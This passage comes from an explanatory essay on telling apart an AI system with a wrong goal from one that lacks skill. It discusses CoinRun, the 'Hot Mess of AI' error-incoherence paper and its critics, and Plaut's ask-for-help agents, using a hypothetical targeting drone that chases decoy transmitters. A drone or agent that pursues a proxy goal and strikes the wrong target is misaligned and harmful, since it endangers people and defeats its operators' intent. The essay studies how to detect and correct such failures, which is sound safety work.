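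The objection is convincing for a classifier on its own. In CoinRun, an observer can see that the agent still jumps and dodges competently when it heads for the wrong place. A classifier's only skill is recognition, so if recognition fails, no other skill remains to show that the system is still competent. The choice of term also makes little difference to the repair, since the tank network in the story would need photographs of tanks in sunshine and of empty woods under cloud either way.

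The distinction between a wrong goal and a lack of skill becomes useful again once a classifier steers something. If a drone has one component that recognises radars and another that flies towards them, engineers can test the recogniser separately and replace it. If they trained the drone as a single system, as with the hypothetical radar hunter, it may have no separate recogniser to test, so they would have to infer the fault from where it flies.

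### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Another approach is to see whether a system fails in the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked whether advanced AI would fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal at all. For most tasks they collected at least 30 attempts at each question and split the error into two parts:

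error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more its errors came from variance. Questions that took longer were also harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts varied more but were about equally accurate.

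The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as scattered as those of smaller models, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures would more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

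If the finding holds for military planning software, one remedy is to query the software several times and average its answers, which reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues note that this may be impractical when actions are irreversible, as a drone strike is.

The paper drew quick criticism. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum post by a writer called RobertM, objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias that reflects what a system tends to pursue. This is the most important criticism for the question of goals, and an invented example shows why. Suppose four drones each make many flights against a radar and always land 3 km from it:

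| Drone | Where it lands | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chases one decoy** | Always to the east | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Has a faulty compass** | Always to the east | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Chases whichever of two decoys is on** | East or west equally often | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| **Turns the wrong way at random** | East or west equally often | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The two drones that chase decoys have the wrong goal, and the other two lack skill. The measure cannot distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill, because it scores one drone of each kind at 0 and the other at 1. An engineer can still use it to tell whether repeating the attempt would help.

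RobertM also pointed out that the measure is a ratio, so a nearly perfect model could score as highly incoherent. He considered the conclusions about future AI unjustified. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for sloppiness in the accompanying blog post and revised it, but he defended the paper, calling the link between task length and scattered errors extremely robust. He also argued that a model whose few errors were scattered would be safer than one whose errors all pointed the same way.

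Other critics questioned what the scatter means. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a short argument may justify fewer of the possible answers than a long one. The extra scatter in long attempts would then come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single measure combines failures with different causes and fixes.

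Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, describes another kind of failure that she thinks the measure misses, in which a model's answers stay consistent and pass every check while gradually departing from reality. This drift would show up as bias if the answers were compared with up-to-date correct ones. But an army whose detector is out of date often lacks those correct answers, so her warning applies well to war.

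### Caution without a diagnosis

Plaut proposes treating many safety failures, including wrong goals, as misgeneralization. He reasons that developers would not normally release a system that behaved badly in training, so bad behavior in use probably comes from some difference between training and use. He allows for exceptions, such as faults too rare for testers to have seen and harm from interactions between individually safe systems.

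This approach tests whether a system's good behavior continues in new conditions, so nobody needs to discover the system's true goal, which Plaut says one cannot observe directly and which may not be a coherent idea. He still sees a significant difference between a system that tries to be safe but fails and one that does not try. In both cases, his remedy is for the system to recognise that it is in unfamiliar conditions, ask a person for help, and do something safe in the meantime.

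Recognising those conditions proved difficult. Plaut and his colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask a more expert player to take over for the rest of a level. Several sophisticated detectors of out-of-distribution inputs did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. Two simple rules did best. One was to ask whenever the agent did not give any action a high probability. The other was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, so the longer an agent spent on a level, the more likely it was to have asked.

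Plaut suspects that moving a small coin is too subtle a change for the usual detectors to catch. He also warns that asking for help after a delay worked only because running to the wall does no harm in the game. A drone that delayed could strike a hospital before it asked for help.

In another experiment by Plaut's group, 12 language-model agents carried out 144 simulated tasks. Telling them when to quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. Plaut acknowledges that merely mentioning safety might explain the gain. A weapon could have a similar rule for aborting an attack, but an enemy who learned what triggered the rule could stop attacks at will.

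This may be all a commander needs to decide whether to ground a fleet of drones, but the engineers who have to repair the fleet still need to know what went wrong.

### Three tests for the radar-hunting drone

The experiments suggest three tests for the hypothetical drone that flew to a decoy transmitter while the real radar was silent.

| Test | Result if it lacks skill | Result if it has the wrong goal |
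|---|---|---|
| **Separate the radar from the signal** | Reaches neither reliably | Flies to the signal |
| **Score it on reaching transmitters** | Low score | High score |
| **Try a more capable version** | Reaches more radars | Reaches no more radars, or fewer |

To test whether a drone flies to the radar or to its signal, engineers place a silent radar in plain view and a transmitter a few kilometres away. The transmitter should be a bare antenna on a pole, so that it is unlikely to look like a radar to the drone's camera. If the drone flies to the antenna in all ten trials, the engineers can be 95% confident that it would do so at least 74% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

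They also need to know that the drone could have found the silent radar. They can test this by flying it with no transmitter nearby. If it reaches the radar, it has the ability. If it wanders, the result is ambiguous, because a drone that could find the radar but seeks only signals would wander too. The definition used by Shah and colleagues suggests also training the drone briefly on a few silent radars. If it learns much faster than an untrained drone would, it probably had the ability already.

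These trials need few flights, but they require data on enemy radars with their transmitters off. Armies often find radars by their transmissions, so their records will contain many radars that were on and few that were off. This shortage let the drone learn the wrong goal, and it also makes that goal hard to detect. Engineers could test the drone on one of their own radars, but if it failed to find the radar, the reason might only be that the radar looks different from the enemy's.

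Testers also have to suspect the right proxy. If every radar in training stood on a hill, beside a road and next to a hot generator, the drone might be following any of these. Five such features, each present or absent, make 32 combinations, and testing each one ten times would take 320 flights. A careful design could use fewer, but testers can't plan to vary a feature they haven't thought of.

**Scoring the drone on the proxy.** *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes this check for simulated agents. The researchers put agents in levels where the proxy and the true goal differed, and scored each agent on the proxy. They had never used that score in training. Agents that did badly at the true goal still did well at the proxy, which suggested that they had kept their skill.

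Engineers would count how often the drone reaches a transmitter. If it reached 95% of radars in training and now reaches 90% of decoys, it has kept its flying skill. If it reaches only 5%, they should compare that rate with how often a drone flying at random would pass a decoy, as Langosco and colleagues did with the invisible coin.

This test requires a record of the whole flight, which battle seldom provides. A drone that hits a decoy destroys itself, and jamming may have cut its video link long before. Wreckage beside a decoy does not show whether the drone flew straight there or came down by chance. Jamming can also make a drone with the wrong goal fly so badly that it looks lost. The test therefore works best on a range without jamming, where engineers move the signal and change nothing else.

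Testing a more capable version may help show whether a drone has the wrong goal or lacks skill. Better flying should help a drone that lacks skill, but a drone that chases transmitters may reach fewer radars as it improves. A clumsy version might occasionally come across a silent radar by accident, which an expert version would miss by flying straight to the decoy every time.

The versions should differ only in how long the engineers trained them. If the better version also had new data or a new design, it might have learned a different goal. The comparison also takes many flights. Engineers need about 290 flights with each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that reaches 20% of radars from one that reaches 30%.

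Wartime records are a poor substitute for those flights because the enemy changes methods between versions. If version five does worse than version four, the cause may be a wrong goal or a better decoy. To tell which, engineers would have to fly both versions under the old conditions, which means keeping examples of decoys that the enemy may have abandoned.

### What more data can repair

More training runs with transmitting radars may teach the drone to fly in high wind, but they cannot distinguish between its two possible goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally that an agent trained in an environment that fits two goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere.

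A simple model by Barzdukas and colleagues suggests that such training can even make matters worse. It treats a system as a mixture of fixed ways of behaving, or policies. Policy *i* has a share *w*ᵢ of the mixture and earns an average reward *r*ᵢ, and the whole mixture earns an average of *R*. Training changes the strength of each policy, from which its share is calculated, at the rate

*w*ᵢ × (*r*ᵢ − *R*).

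Suppose the drone starts as a mix of 30% transmitter-chaser, 20% radar-seeker and 50% aimless wanderer. With every radar switched on, chasing and seeking each score 1 point and wandering scores 0. The chaser and the seeker both take share from the wanderer, but the chaser gains faster because it started with a larger share than the seeker. By the time the wanderer has shrunk to 1%, the chaser has 82% and the seeker 17%. The drone's score has risen from 0.5 to 0.99, which its engineers would reasonably see as a success.

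Now suppose that 2% of the runs have a silent radar and a decoy. The chaser earns 0.98 points on average and the seeker still earns 1. In the model, that small difference eliminates the chaser if training lasts long enough. Real networks do not consist of fixed policies, but in CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels also made a large difference.

A war can supply these examples. Once the enemy starts switching off its radars, every flight to a decoy becomes a usable example of the two goals differing, if someone records it and finds out where the real radar was. Retraining on these flights could correct the drone's goal as well as its flying. If the army trains only on successful strikes, most of its examples will be of radars that were transmitting, and the drone will keep learning to chase the signal.
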